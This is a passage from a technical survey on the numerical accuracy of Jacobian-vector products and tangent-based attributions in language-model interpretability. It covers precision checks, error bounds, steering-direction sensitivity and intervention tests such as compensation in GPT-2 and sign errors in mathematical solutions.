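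The effect of quantisation on these readings differed substantially between settings, so a result from one version of a model may not hold for another. But quantisation changes the weights, and the quantised network has its own exact tangents, so a change in the readings doesn't show numerical error in the tangents. The score also depends only on how the prompts rank by count, so it would miss any error that left the ranking unchanged.

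Generated text can be even more sensitive to precision. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models factual questions, objected to the answers, and had a separate model judge whether they abandoned correct answers. Before the main study, they ran one model at three precisions. The verdicts matched those from the float32 run in 88.4% of episodes for bfloat16 and 89.6% for float16. Both were below the 95% minimum they had set in advance, so they ran the whole study in float32.

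These measurements are of outputs, and a single changed token can explain them. The model always chose the token with the highest logit. If the two highest logits differ by less than the rounding error, rounding can change which is higher, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token. This may be why float16, whose unit roundoff is eight times smaller than bfloat16's, did hardly any better. If the judge graded identical answers inconsistently, that would also explain some of the disagreement.

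Using float32 doesn't guarantee identical text either. Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same Llama-3.1-8B weights in float32 in two text-generation programs. The one that allowed interventions on the activations fell into repetitive loops in 13% of episodes, compared with under 1% for the other, so they compared interventions only with baselines from the same program. Tests of a tangent's prediction against generated text need the same precaution, or a change of software could look like the effect of a direction.

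Switching from a CPU to a GPU at the same precision had less effect, and the directions extracted on the two devices had a cosine similarity of 1.0000.

### The dot-product check

A direction's score should be the same whether one computes it as $u^\top(Jv)$, using forward mode for $Jv$, or as $(J^\top u)^\top v$, using backpropagation for $J^\top u$. Comparing the two results is therefore a check on the tangent. The difference should be divided by $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert Jv\rVert$ rather than by the score, which may be close to zero. The check takes little computation and finds a missing term in a tangent rule if the backward rule is correct.

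Krishna and colleagues used a related check. Power iteration gave them a direction $v_1$ and its response $Jv_1$, whose length is $\sigma_1$. They scaled the response to unit length, multiplied it by $J^\top$, and compared the length of the result with $\sigma_1$. The two lengths agreed within 1.3% in 1,100 cases. Even in exact arithmetic, the result is slightly too long unless $v_1$ has fully converged, so the 1.3% doesn't measure rounding error alone.

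The identity can hold when both products are wrong. If a program treats the attention probabilities as constants, forward mode and backpropagation differentiate the same wrong function, so they agree. The check is even weaker when two nested reverse passes compute the Jacobian-vector product. If the backward rule multiplies by $(J+E)^\top$ instead of $J^\top$, where $E$ is some error, the second pass returns $(J+E)v$, and the check succeeds however large $E$ is.

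Comparing the network's two products also fails to detect a wrong input tangent. The image-like 3D generator of Yang and colleagues receives time as $1000t$, so the correct input tangent for a change in $t$ is 1,000. An input tangent of 1 would make the time derivative 1,000 times too small, but the two products would still match.

A check with random vectors can miss an error confined to a few directions. In a residual stream of width 4,096, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. It is therefore worth repeating the check with the directions and readouts that the attribution will use.

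### The Taylor test

The Taylor test compares the tangent with the function itself. Run the suffix at $h$ and at $h+\varepsilon v$, and compute the residual

$$\lVert f(h+\varepsilon v)-f(h)-\varepsilon Jv\rVert.$$

If the tangent is correct, the largest term in the residual is the curvature term, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the step $\varepsilon$ should divide the residual by about four. If the tangent is wrong by $e$, the residual also contains a term of size $\varepsilon\lVert e\rVert$, and for small steps halving $\varepsilon$ only halves the residual.

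The table shows the test's results on the first axis of the tanh example for the correct tangent, a tangent about 5% too large, and the correct tangent with outputs rounded to bfloat16.

| Step | Correct tangent | Tangent 5% too large | Correct tangent, bfloat16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0124 | 0.0204 | 0.0117 |
| 0.05 | 0.0031 | 0.0072 | 0.0059 |
| 0.025 | 0.0008 | 0.0028 | 0.0049 |
| 0.0125 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.0054 |

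In the second column, each residual is about a quarter of the one before. In the third, the factor by which the residual shrinks at each step falls from 2.9 towards 2. In the last column, the residual levels off at about 0.005, so the test fails even though the tangent is correct. The test needs function evaluations in float32 or float64.

The test catches frozen attention probabilities and wrong input tangents, which the dot-product check misses. But it can't verify a tangent much more accurately than a finite difference could measure it, because the same balance between curvature and rounding limits both. With unit curvature and an output error of 10⁻⁶, a tangent error of about 0.001 can go undetected. This is enough to find most mistakes in a formula, but not to confirm the sign of a nearly cancelled effect of 0.0005.

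It also tests only one direction at one activation, and it misses any steep region or switch between experts just beyond the largest step. Krishna and colleagues compared many states at a single step size, one ten-thousandth of the state's length. The median ratio between the actual growth and the growth the Jacobian predicted was 1.00. This confirms the typical length of the response but not its direction, and the median could be 1.00 even if a minority of cases were far off.

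The forward runs must come from the original model. If someone rewrites a model to make it differentiable and uses the rewritten version for both the tangent and the test, a mistake in the rewriting affects both. Krishna and colleagues checked for this separately and found that their differentiable version reproduced the original float32 forward pass with a maximum difference of exactly zero.

### A rerun at higher precision

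Rounding error can be measured directly by recomputing the same tangent at higher precision. The second run converts the stored weights and the activation at the cut to float32 or float64, then pushes the same direction through the suffix. Its result is the reference for calculating the relative tangent error of the original. Both runs use the same activation to isolate the suffix's error, since rerunning the prefix at higher precision would slightly change the starting point.

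The conversion to float32 has to happen before the multiplications, because adding up bfloat16 numbers in float32 preserves any error they already contain, as the four-key example showed. TF32 also has to be off, or the rerun may be much less precise than full float32.

Fused kernels often don't support float64, so a rerun may change the kernel as well as the precision. A third run with ordinary attention at the original precision separates the two effects. Memory is the other obstacle, since the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take 16 GB in bfloat16, 32 GB in float32 and 64 GB in float64. However, only the suffix needs to be converted.

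The rerun should use real prompts and the layers under study. According to *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, developers usually validate fused kernels on random, well-behaved inputs, which lack the large keys and concentrated attention that caused the errors it reports. A small error on random inputs is therefore weak evidence that the error will be small in a trained model.

Higher precision does not correct a mistake in the formula. Freezing the attention probabilities, for example, gives the same wrong tangent in float64 as in bfloat16, just with less rounding error. As Chae points out, float64 also can't recover the precision the weights lost if they were saved in a lower-precision format. It gives a more accurate tangent of the saved model, which is usually the model of interest.

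When a full rerun takes too much memory, random rounding can estimate how many digits are reliable. Chen's software runs several copies of a calculation together, usually three, and rounds each result up or down at random. For $n$ copies with mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$, the estimated number of reliable decimal digits is

$$\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt n\,|\bar y|}{t\,s},$$

where $t$ is a constant from Student's t-distribution, about 4.3 for three copies at 95% confidence. If three copies of a tangent entry come out as −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52, the formula gives one reliable digit. The method can show which operation lost the digits, but it can't see the individual steps inside a fused kernel. For attention, it would have to run on the ordinary version, which may round differently from the kernel that produced the attribution.

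## How tangent errors change the conclusions

When a computed tangent differs from a higher-precision rerun by 1% of its length, the attribution score may be wrong by much less than 1%, or it may have the wrong sign, depending on the error's direction relative to the readout. Whether the error matters also depends on the claim, because a ranking can be correct even when the scores used to produce it are wrong.

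### How a local error reaches the score

Split the suffix into $n$ steps, where a step can be a whole layer or a single operation. The exact tangent after step $k$ is $t_k = J_k t_{k-1}$, starting from $t_0 = v$. The computer returns

$$\hat t_k = J_k\hat t_{k-1} + e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the local error. It is the difference between what step $k$ returned and what its exact Jacobian would have returned for the same incoming tangent. If the step used slightly wrong activation values, that also counts towards $e_k$.

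Let $\lambda_k$ be the readout's exact cotangent after step $k$, so that $\lambda_n = u$ and $\lambda_{k-1} = J_k^\top\lambda_k$. The accumulated error $d_k = \hat t_k - t_k$ follows the rule $d_k = J_k d_{k-1} + e_k$. Taking the dot product with $\lambda_k$ gives

$$\lambda_k\cdot d_k = \lambda_{k-1}\cdot d_{k-1} + \lambda_k\cdot e_k.$$

Since $d_0$ is zero, adding up the steps gives the error in the score:

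$$u\cdot\hat t_n - u\cdot t_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda_k\cdot e_k.$$

This holds exactly, even for large errors, because each tangent is a linear function of the one before it.

Take two steps with

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

the direction $v=(1,1)$ and the readout $u=(1,-1)$. The exact tangents are $(2,1)$ and $(4,\,0.5)$, so the score is 3.5. The cotangents are $\lambda_1=(2,\,-0.5)$ and $\lambda_2=(1,-1)$. Now suppose each step adds the same error, $(0.01,\,0.01)$. The error from step 1 changes the score by $0.02-0.005=0.015$, and the error from step 2 changes it by $0.01-0.01=0$. Carrying the errors through by hand gives a final tangent of $(4.03,\,0.515)$ and a score of 3.515, as predicted.

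If the score comes from backpropagation, each local error in the cotangent changes the score by its dot product with the exact tangent at that point. The query gradients in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* had errors along the mean key, so these errors would change a direction's score only if a push along that direction moved the queries along the mean key.

### Finding the layers that need precision

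One backward pass returns the cotangents at every step. The local errors are unknown, but we can estimate their size, because it depends on the unit roundoff. Rounding the tangent once after step $k$ therefore changes the score by at most

$$\text{unit roundoff}\times\sum_i |\lambda_{k,i}\,t_{k,i}|.$$

Without the absolute values, this sum would be $\lambda_k\cdot t_k$, which equals the score at every step. Layers differ only in how much the positive and negative products cancel. Suppose these add up to $0.6-0.1$ at one layer and $50-49.5$ at another, giving a score of 0.5 at both. Rounding the tangent to bfloat16 can change the score by at most 0.003 at the first layer, but by up to 0.39 at the second, so the second layer is the one to run in float32.

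The calculation has to include the tangents inside attention, because large terms can nearly cancel there even when the tangents entering and leaving attention have ordinary sizes. In the earlier example, the score tangents are 301 and 300 and their cotangents are −0.5 and 0.5, so the products are −150.5 and 150, which sum to an output tangent of −0.5. Rounding 301 to 300 is a local error of −1, which adds 0.5 to the output tangent and makes it zero. The estimate therefore requires ordinary attention, since a fused kernel doesn't expose the score tangents.

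*Fast And Automatic Floating Point Error Analysis With CHEF-FP* (Singh, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier use of this idea in scientific computing. Its tool multiplies the rounding error of each variable in a program by the derivative of the output with respect to that variable. It then helps the user move the least sensitive variables to lower precision until the estimated total error reaches a chosen threshold. This sped up an option-pricing program by 65% and a linear solver by 8%. The estimate leaves out higher-order terms for an ordinary program, because the output is a nonlinear function of its variables, but there are no such terms for tangents.

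The cotangents only have to be roughly right to identify the sensitive layers, so the backward pass can usually run at the model's normal precision. If the gradients may be badly wrong, the backward pass should run in float32.

### From tangent error to score error

Often we know only how long the final error is. Let $r$ be the relative tangent error, $e$ the error in the output tangent $t$, and $\theta$ the angle between $t$ and the readout vector $u$. The score is $\lVert u\rVert\lVert t\rVert\cos\theta$. The error in the score is $u\cdot e$, which can't exceed $\lVert u\rVert\lVert e\rVert = r\lVert u\rVert\lVert t\rVert$. Dividing one by the other gives

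$$\frac{|\text{error in the score}|}{|\text{score}|} \le \frac{r}{|\cos\theta|}.$$

If the output is the final residual stream, with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$. A readout largely unrelated to the tangent will therefore have a cosine of about this size with it, and a tangent error of 1% can then change the score by 64%.

This happens only if the error points along the readout $u$. If the error has a random direction, only about 1/64 of its length lies along $u$, so a tangent error of 1% typically produces a score error of $1\%\times\tfrac{1}{64}\div\tfrac{1}{64}=1\%$. The table gives both figures.

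| Cosine between tangent and readout | Score error, aligned with the readout | Score error, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.016% |
| 1/8 | 8% | 0.13% |
| 1/64 | 64% | 1% |
| 1/640 | 640% | 10% |

Rounding errors scattered over thousands of entries probably behave much like the last column, but errors with a common cause may not. For example, a tangent rule that omits the change in attention probabilities leaves out a whole mechanism, and if the readout depends on that mechanism, the error may be nearly aligned with $u$. With a high-precision rerun, we can check this by subtracting the two tangents and taking the dot product of the difference with $u$.

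The bound can also be far too loose. Suppose the output is a vector of 100,000 logits whose tangents are all around 1, and the readout is the difference between two of them, with tangents of 1.5 and 0.5. The cosine is about 0.002, so the bound allows a 1% tangent error to change the score by almost 450%. But if each entry is off by at most 1%, the difference changes by at most $0.015+0.005=0.02$, or 2%. When errors are proportional to the entries, the sum of the absolute products of readout weights and tangents gives a better estimate of the possible change than the cosine does.

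### Why a high cosine between tangents is not enough

People often compare two tangents by cosine similarity, for example after changing the precision or the attention kernel. A high value shows that the tangents point in nearly the same direction, but a weak readout may depend on the small component where they differ. The tangents $(100,\,1)$ and $(100,\,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but if the readout is the second coordinate, their scores have opposite signs.

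The score is guaranteed to have the correct sign only if the angle between the approximate and exact tangents is smaller than the angle between the exact tangent and the nearest vector with a score of zero. The cosine similarity between the two tangents must therefore exceed $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the readout and the exact tangent. If $\cos\theta$ is 1/64, the similarity must exceed 0.99988. A similarity of 0.999 guarantees the sign only for readouts whose cosine with the exact tangent is above 0.045.

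### Requirements for each kind of claim

A limited search found no published tolerance for tangent errors in interpretability. Papers tend to report their settings instead. For example, Ostrow and colleagues and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) both computed Jacobians in float32 with ordinary attention. Erramilli comes closest to a standard by having users declare a tolerance for the error on held-out interventions, no lower than the measurement noise, but he sets no figure for tangents. The requirements below are therefore simple derivations, not an accepted standard.

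Let $b$ be the largest possible error in a score.

| Claim | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The direction raises the readout | Computed score above $b$ | With $b=0.05$, a score of 0.30 is positive, but the sign of 0.03 is unknown |
| The score is accurate to 10% | $b$ at most 10% of the true score | A true score of 0.30 allows an error of 0.03 |
| The score exceeds a threshold | Distance from the threshold above $b$ | A score of 0.32 and a threshold of 0.30 need an error below 0.02 |
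| Direction A outranks direction B | Gap above the sum of both errors | Scores of 0.50 and 0.46 with errors of 0.01 and 0.02 are safely ranked, since 0.04 exceeds 0.03 |
| The top singular direction is accurate to 5° | Jacobian error small compared with the gap between singular values | Singular values of 1.68 and 1.00 allow an error of norm 0.05, which turns the direction by at most 4.6° |

**Sign and magnitude.** The score's sign is guaranteed correct if the relative tangent error $r$ satisfies $r<|\cos\theta|$, and the score is accurate to a fraction $p$ if $r\le p\,|\cos\theta|$. When the cosine is 1/64, the tangent error must be below 1.6% for the correct sign and 0.16% for 10% accuracy. The earlier rough estimate for bfloat16 over 32 layers was also about 1.6%, so bfloat16 doesn't guarantee even the sign for such a readout. Float32 error would be more than 10,000 times smaller than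 the sign threshold, barring severe cancellation.

**Thresholds.** Claiming that a direction has no meaningful effect means claiming that the magnitude of its score is below some small value. Such a claim can be justified even when the relative error is enormous. If the computed score is 0.001 and the error is at most 0.01, we don't know the sign of the effect, but we know its magnitude is less than 0.02. Ruling out a side effect may therefore require less precision than measuring it.

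**Rankings.** Requiring the gap to exceed the sum of the errors is often too strict, since an error that both scores share cancels in the difference. The Jacobian-vector product is linear, so the gap is itself a score:

$$u^\top Jv_A - u^\top Jv_B = u^\top J(v_A-v_B).$$

To compare two directions, we can compute the Jacobian-vector product along their difference, $v_A-v_B$, and check its sign. This works best when the directions are similar, because the difference is then a short tangent and its rounding errors are usually smaller too. We must subtract before rounding anything to low precision.

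Tangent errors can change which directions are in the top 20 only if they are large enough to close the gap between the 20th and 21st scores. With thousands of candidates, many scores near the cutoff may differ by less than their errors. Reporting those directions as tied is more honest than ranking them.

An error that multiplies every score by the same positive factor changes the magnitudes but not the signs or ranks. Erramilli found something close to this when he used tangent scores to predict the effects of finite interventions. At the larger of his intervention sizes, multiplying all the scores by one fitted factor raised the share of held-out variance they explained from 0.818 to 0.960. Most of the error was apparently a common scale factor, though it came from the finite step rather than rounding.

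Chen's estimate of the number of reliable digits, made from randomly rounded copies, fits the same scheme. A value of zero or less means the score's confidence interval includes zero, so the sign is undecided. One digit means an error of about 10%, and two digits about 1%. For the earlier copies of −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52, the interval runs from −0.55 to −0.45, so the sign is clear, but whether the direction outranks one with a score of −0.53 is not.

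### The top singular direction

Power iteration can return the wrong direction if the Jacobian products contain errors. Let the computed Jacobian be $J+E$, let $\lVert E\rVert$ be the largest singular value of the error, and let $\Delta=\sigma_1-\sigma_2$ be the gap between the two largest singular values of $J$. Wedin's theorem, in the form Ostrow and colleagues use, bounds the angle $\phi$ between the exact and the computed top direction:

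$$\sin\phi \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\Delta-\lVert E\rVert}, \qquad \lVert E\rVert<\Delta.$$

The theorem holds for any error matrix $E$, not just the part of the Jacobian that varies between contexts. Versions of it differ slightly. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) divides by the gap between the exact $\sigma_1$ and the perturbed $\sigma_2$. The perturbed $\sigma_2$ can be larger than the exact one by up to $\lVert E\rVert$, which is why the formula above subtracts $\lVert E\rVert$. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), a textbook treatment, has an extra factor of $\sqrt2$ because it measures distance differently.

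The gap matters more than the size of the response. In the two-dimensional example the singular values are 1.68 and 1, so the gap is 0.68. An error of 1% of the largest value, or 0.0168, turns the top direction by at most 1.5°. If the second singular value were 1.66 instead, the gap would be 0.02 and the bound would exceed 1, which tells us nothing. The direction really can be that unstable. Adding 0.0168 to both off-diagonal entries of

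$$\begin{pmatrix}1.68&0\\0&1.66\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the top direction by about 30°.

In such a case, the plane containing both directions may still be accurate. The theorem also covers the top $k$ directions together, with the relevant gap between $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_{k+1}$. So if the third singular value is much smaller than the second, a researcher can report the plane with confidence but shouldn't interpret a single direction in it as a concept.

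Measuring $\lVert E\rVert$ would take a lot of compute, but the sharper forms of the theorem in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* and *Spectral Methods for Data Science* need only the larger of $\lVert Ev_1\rVert$ and $\lVert E^\top u_1\rVert$, where $v_1$ and $u_1$ are the top input and output directions. The theorem works with either matrix as the reference, so we can use the computed directions. We then rerun one Jacobian-vector product with $v_1$ and one vector-Jacobian product with $u_1$ at high precision, and measure how much each result changes. We still need to estimate the second singular value to get the gap.

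Wedin's bound covers the worst possible error. Random errors usually do less damage because they rarely point in the harmful direction. A random matrix $E$ of width 4,096 has a norm about 128 times its typical entry. But to first order, how far $v_1$ turns towards $v_2$ depends on $E$ only through $u_1^\top Ev_2$ and $u_2^\top Ev_1$, each about as large as a typical entry. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out that Wedin's bound can be loose or even uninformative under random noise, because it requires a gap comparable to the noise level. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) had already improved on the classical bounds for this case.

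### Errors in a steering direction

A steering direction may come from solving an equation that contains the Jacobian, and the solution can magnify errors too. The method of Wang and colleagues solves

$$(G+\alpha I)\,\delta = q,$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the concept score, $G$ predicts how much a step disturbs the output distribution, and $\alpha$ is the multiple of the identity that makes the inverse stable. Suppose the computed $G$ is wrong by at most $\eta$ (measured by the largest singular value of the error) and the computed $q$ by at most $\xi$. Let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $G+\alpha I$. They prove that if $\eta<\mu$, the error in the solution is at most

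$$\frac{\eta}{\mu(\mu-\eta)}\,\lVert q\rVert + \frac{\xi}{\mu-\eta}.$$

If $q=(1,1)$, $G$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $\alpha=0$, the exact solution is $(0.25,\,1)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\xi=0.05$, the bound is $0.157+0.056=0.213$, or 21% of the solution's length.

Raising $\alpha$ to 1 doubles $\mu$ and lowers the bound to 0.064, or 12% of the new solution's length. However, the exact solution is now $(0.2,\,0.5)$, which points about 8° away from the original. A larger $\alpha$ makes the direction less sensitive to numerical error by changing the problem being solved.

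The condition $\eta<\mu$ is hard to meet because errors in $G$ tend to scale with its largest eigenvalue, while $\mu$ is the smallest. If the largest is 1,000 times $\mu$, a relative error of 0.1% in $G$ violates the condition. Because $G=J^\top FJ$ contains the Jacobian twice, an error of about 0.05% in the Jacobian, weighted by $F$, could be enough. In the 50 directions that Wang and colleagues kept for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G$ ranged from 2,900 to 120,000 across layers. They set $\alpha$ to the median positive eigenvalue, which lowers the ratio.

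The paper lists the approximations in its calculation but doesn't give values of $\eta$ or $\xi$ for them, so the theorem gives a sufficient accuracy but doesn't show that the computed directions reach it. The better evidence is that these directions had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

That success may not require an accurate direction at all. Wang and colleagues also show that if a step raises the concept score by the right amount but differs from the best step by $e$, the extra disturbance to the output is, to second order,

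$$\tfrac12\,e^\top Ge.$$

An error along a direction where $G$ is nearly zero therefore has almost no effect. Give the example a third axis along which $G$ is 0.0001 and $q$ is zero. The best step that raises the concept score by 1 is $(0.2,\,0.8,\,0)$. Compare two inaccurate ones:

| Step | Cosine with the best step | Extra disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.2,\,0.8,\,2)$ | 0.38 | 0.0002 |
| $(0.3,\,0.7,\,0)$ | 0.99 | 0.025 |

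The step that looks much worse by cosine does over 100 times less harm. Wang and colleagues call cosine similarity "the wrong diagnostic" for this reason. (The formula assumes that the quadratic approximation holds, and a step of length two along a nearly flat direction might leave the region where it does.)

### What averaging removes

When a claim is about the average over many prompts, some of the error cancels. Write the tangent error on prompt $i$ as $\beta+z_i$, where $\beta$ is the same on every prompt and the $z_i$ are independent with mean zero. If $z_i$ has a typical length of $s$, the mean squared length of the error in an average over $n$ prompts is

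$$\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term vanishes as $n$ grows. Suppose each tangent has an error of 10%. If the errors are independent with mean zero, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to 1%, and averaging over 1,000 reduces it to 0.3%. If the errors share a component equal to 2% of the tangent, the error of the average is still 2.2% after 100 prompts and 2.0% after 1,000. These figures assume that the exact tangent is the same on every prompt.

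Rounding errors in unrelated numbers are often close to independent. A shared error can come from a missing term in a tangent rule, an input tangent with the wrong scale, or curvature when a finite difference always steps the same way. Errors along a common direction can still mostly cancel when averaged if their signs vary. For example, the error that low-precision attention adds along the mean value vector could be positive on one prompt and negative on the next.

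Averaging over prompts can make a shared error larger relative to the score, because the exact tangents may cancel while the error doesn't. Suppose a direction changes the readout at a rate of +1 in half the prompts and −0.8 in the other half, and every score is 0.02 too high, an error of 2% or 2.5% per prompt. The average score should be 0.10 but comes out as 0.12, which is 20% too high. Directions whose effects vary a lot between contexts therefore need more accurate tangents, as well as more prompts.

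Zero-mean errors cancel only in quantities that are linear in the tangent. If a direction has no effect on any prompt, but rounding makes its score +0.1 on half of them and −0.1 on the rest, the average score is correctly zero, but the average absolute score is 0.1 however many prompts we use. Rounding also inflates the mean squared response, which is otherwise useful for finding directions whose effects change sign. Anyone reporting it should estimate the mean squared error from high-precision reruns and subtract it, or at least check that it is small.

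Repeating the calculation won't reveal an error shared across prompts. Wang and colleagues note that their finite-difference products are reproducible to machine precision, but a deterministic program would reproduce any errors too. Rerunning a sample of prompts at higher precision and averaging the signed differences (original minus rerun) is more informative. If 25 prompts have a mean difference of 0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error is 0.002, so the shared error is probably real. We could then subtract 0.006 from the average over all the prompts, provided the sample is representative. This check would still miss a mistake in the formula, because both runs use the same one.

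## Testing attributions by intervention

Even a tangent accurate to six digits can support a wrong account of a behaviour, because it doesn't show whether the activation ever moves along the direction or how the rest of the network responds to a large move. Answering those questions requires interventions.

### What an exact tangent leaves undecided

Steering along a direction may work even if the model's activations don't ordinarily vary along it, in which case the direction doesn't explain why the model refuses some prompts and not others. Erramilli gives the example of a direction aligned with the entropy of the output, which may steer a model well without representing what the model believes.

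The researcher chooses which candidates to score, such as attention heads or autoencoder features, and these may not match the model's computation. Each score describes one candidate, so if the model uses a combination of two, neither score describes the combination.

Other components may compensate for the intervention. A tangent includes the first-order response of later layers, but not the response of a backup component that becomes active only after a large change.

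The readout may also miss the behaviour. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) steered Gemma and Llama models along difference-of-means directions for concepts such as "desert" and "ocean". When asked whether an unrelated object, such as a piano, is found in the desert, the steered models switched from no to yes for 11 or 12 of 12 objects. In open-ended text on similarly neutral topics, the same kind of steering added at most two mentions of the concept across 12 prompts. A logit difference between "yes" and "no" would capture the change in the models' answers but would be a poor measure of the effect on open-ended text.

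### Predictions in a model with known beliefs

Erramilli examined several of these problems in systems where he could work out the right answer. He trained a small transformer on sequences from two independent hidden Markov models. Each one has a hidden state that changes at random and influences the tokens. A formula gives the exact probability of each hidden state after every token, so we know the probabilities an ideal model would assign.

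In one test, he divided the network into 32 parts, one for each combination of layer and token position, and pushed subsets of them. The tangent predicts that the effect of pushing a subset equals the sum of its parts' scores. At the larger of two step sizes, saturation made the real effects smaller than predicted.

In this test, one fitted factor, the gain, raised the share of held-out variance explained (R²) from 0.818 to 0.960. A map fitted directly to interventions reached 0.969. Eight calibrating interventions were enough to reach 0.948. At the smaller step, the gain raised R² from 0.943 to 0.963. The figures are averages over nine combinations of sequences and subsets, but they all come from one trained model.

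Multiplying attribution scores by a gain can't account for a missing interaction. If the readout is the product $a_1a_2$ and both factors start at zero, both scores are zero, yet raising both factors by 1 raises the readout by 1. Erramilli built an artificial response function with 64 components and four effects, two of which involved pairs of components. Every method without pair terms explained less than half of the held-out variance, and rescaling the scores didn't help.

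He also used estimates to control the small transformer. A controller compared an estimate of the belief about the first hidden state with a target, then pushed the activation to close the gap. He tested this controller with ten estimators of varying accuracy. Less accurate estimators left the belief further from the target, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But a linear probe sometimes controlled the model slightly better than the exact probability did, perhaps because the probe was closer to the state the model actually holds.

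Measuring only the target can miss an intervention's side effects. Erramilli mixed half of the belief about the second hidden state into both the estimate and the push. The mean squared error on the target still fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 of a push aimed at the target alone, but movement of the second belief rose from 0.037 to 0.079.

### The choice of candidates

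Whether we need interaction terms to describe a model can depend on which coordinates we include. Erramilli showed this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a transformer with labelled coordinates. One program detects the letter A followed by B. If the candidate coordinates include the one for the finished detector, a sum of separate effects describes the output perfectly. If they include only "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", a sum explains about half of the detector's variance. Adding the product of the two raises R² to 1.0.

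The tangent has the same problem with a product of two conditions. When neither condition holds, the slope along each is zero. When only the first holds, the slope is still zero along the first but is one along the second. A researcher could conclude from these prompts that the first condition, which depends on the previous token, never matters.

Erramilli tested whether the output depends on the detector by removing the detector's coordinates from the final residual stream. In one version of the program, this lowered R² for the output from 1.00 to about −0.05. Writing back a reconstruction made from separate effects raised R² to only 0.55, while a reconstruction that included the product restored it to 1.00.

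### Compensation in GPT-2

GPT-2-small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name contains the components needed to compensate when some heads are removed. Earlier research identified three attention heads that write the correct name, eight backups that can do the same job, and two heads that suppress names other heads have already copied. Erramilli removed whole groups of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured the correct name's logit minus the wrong one's.

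| Groups removed | First alone | Second alone | Both, if effects added up | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name writers and backups (one prompt form) | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.81 | −1.87 |
| Name writers and suppressors (average of eight forms) | −0.30 | +2.27 | +1.97 | +0.14 |

Removing the backups lowers the correct name's score by 0.35 when the name writers are in place and by 1.41, four times as much, when they are gone. Removing the suppressors raises the score a great deal while the name writers are active, but has little effect once those heads are gone because there is little left to suppress.

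Including these interactions also improves prediction. Erramilli removed 239 sets of heads and predicted the effect of sets left out of the fit. A model that added up the groups' effects had an R² of 0.752. A term for the interaction between name writers and backups raised it to 0.774, and a term for the interaction between name writers and suppressors raised it to 0.887. The backup term probably helped less because backups matter most when nearly everything is removed, and few of the sets did that. The test used a single prompt template, so the size of the gain may differ on others.

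Interactions between directions sometimes matter little. Erramilli pushed Qwen-2.5-7B along eight directions, each at a different layer, and measured how strongly it favoured refusal openings over compliant ones. A sum of the directions' separate effects, fitted to interventions, had a held-out R² of 0.983, and adding interaction terms for all 28 pairs raised it to 0.984. The test used new prompts and combinations, but its step size lay between the two used for fitting, so it doesn't measure how well the sum extrapolates to stronger pushes.

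### Sign errors in mathematics

Finding where a network makes a decision doesn't guarantee that one can change it there. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then does the rest of the calculation correctly. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and integration by parts. In every model, most of the wrong signs reached their largest lead over the right ones in the last quarter of the layers.

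They then replayed each solution up to the error and subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most. The table shows the results at the strongest dose. They had used some of these cases to choose the layers and the direction.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped, determinants | Wrong minus flipped, integration | Correct minus broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% |
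| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% |

Intervening on the direction changes the sign in four of the five models, while a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases. However, the last column shows that the intervention removes minus signs whether or not they are wrong. In Llama, it removed 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants and changed none of 72 correct plus signs. So we can say that the direction controls the sign, but not that it represents the mistake.

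A second intervention supports this. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the activation just before a wrong sign with the average from correct solutions, and this fixed almost none of the errors. The activations at the layers that always push towards minus were the same in correct and incorrect solutions. The readout is sensitive to the direction, but movement along it doesn't explain why some solutions go wrong and others don't.

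A located direction can affect the logit difference without changing the written sign, because the effect has to exceed the wrong sign's lead. Phi's errors, for example, were among the most sharply located, with 97% and 100% of them peaking in the last quarter of the layers. But about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and on determinants the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits. Removing the contributions of the top 15 layers reduced that lead by only 1.34.

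Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions and pass criteria before scoring the held-out cases, and 23 of 29 predictions passed, including the prediction that steering would fail in Phi. This makes the dissociation more credible than one found after the fact. Their explanation is less convincing. They suggest that layers which always push towards minus can be steered, while layers that amplify an already chosen sign are harder to steer. Yet they classify Llama as a pure amplifier, and it flipped more readily than Qwen, their clearest case of a fixed push. Large leads and redundant layers better explain why steering failed in Phi. The study also located the sign with the logit lens and each layer's direct contribution to the logits, so it tests localisation in general rather than Jacobian-vector products in particular.

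### Jacobian directions in vision adapters

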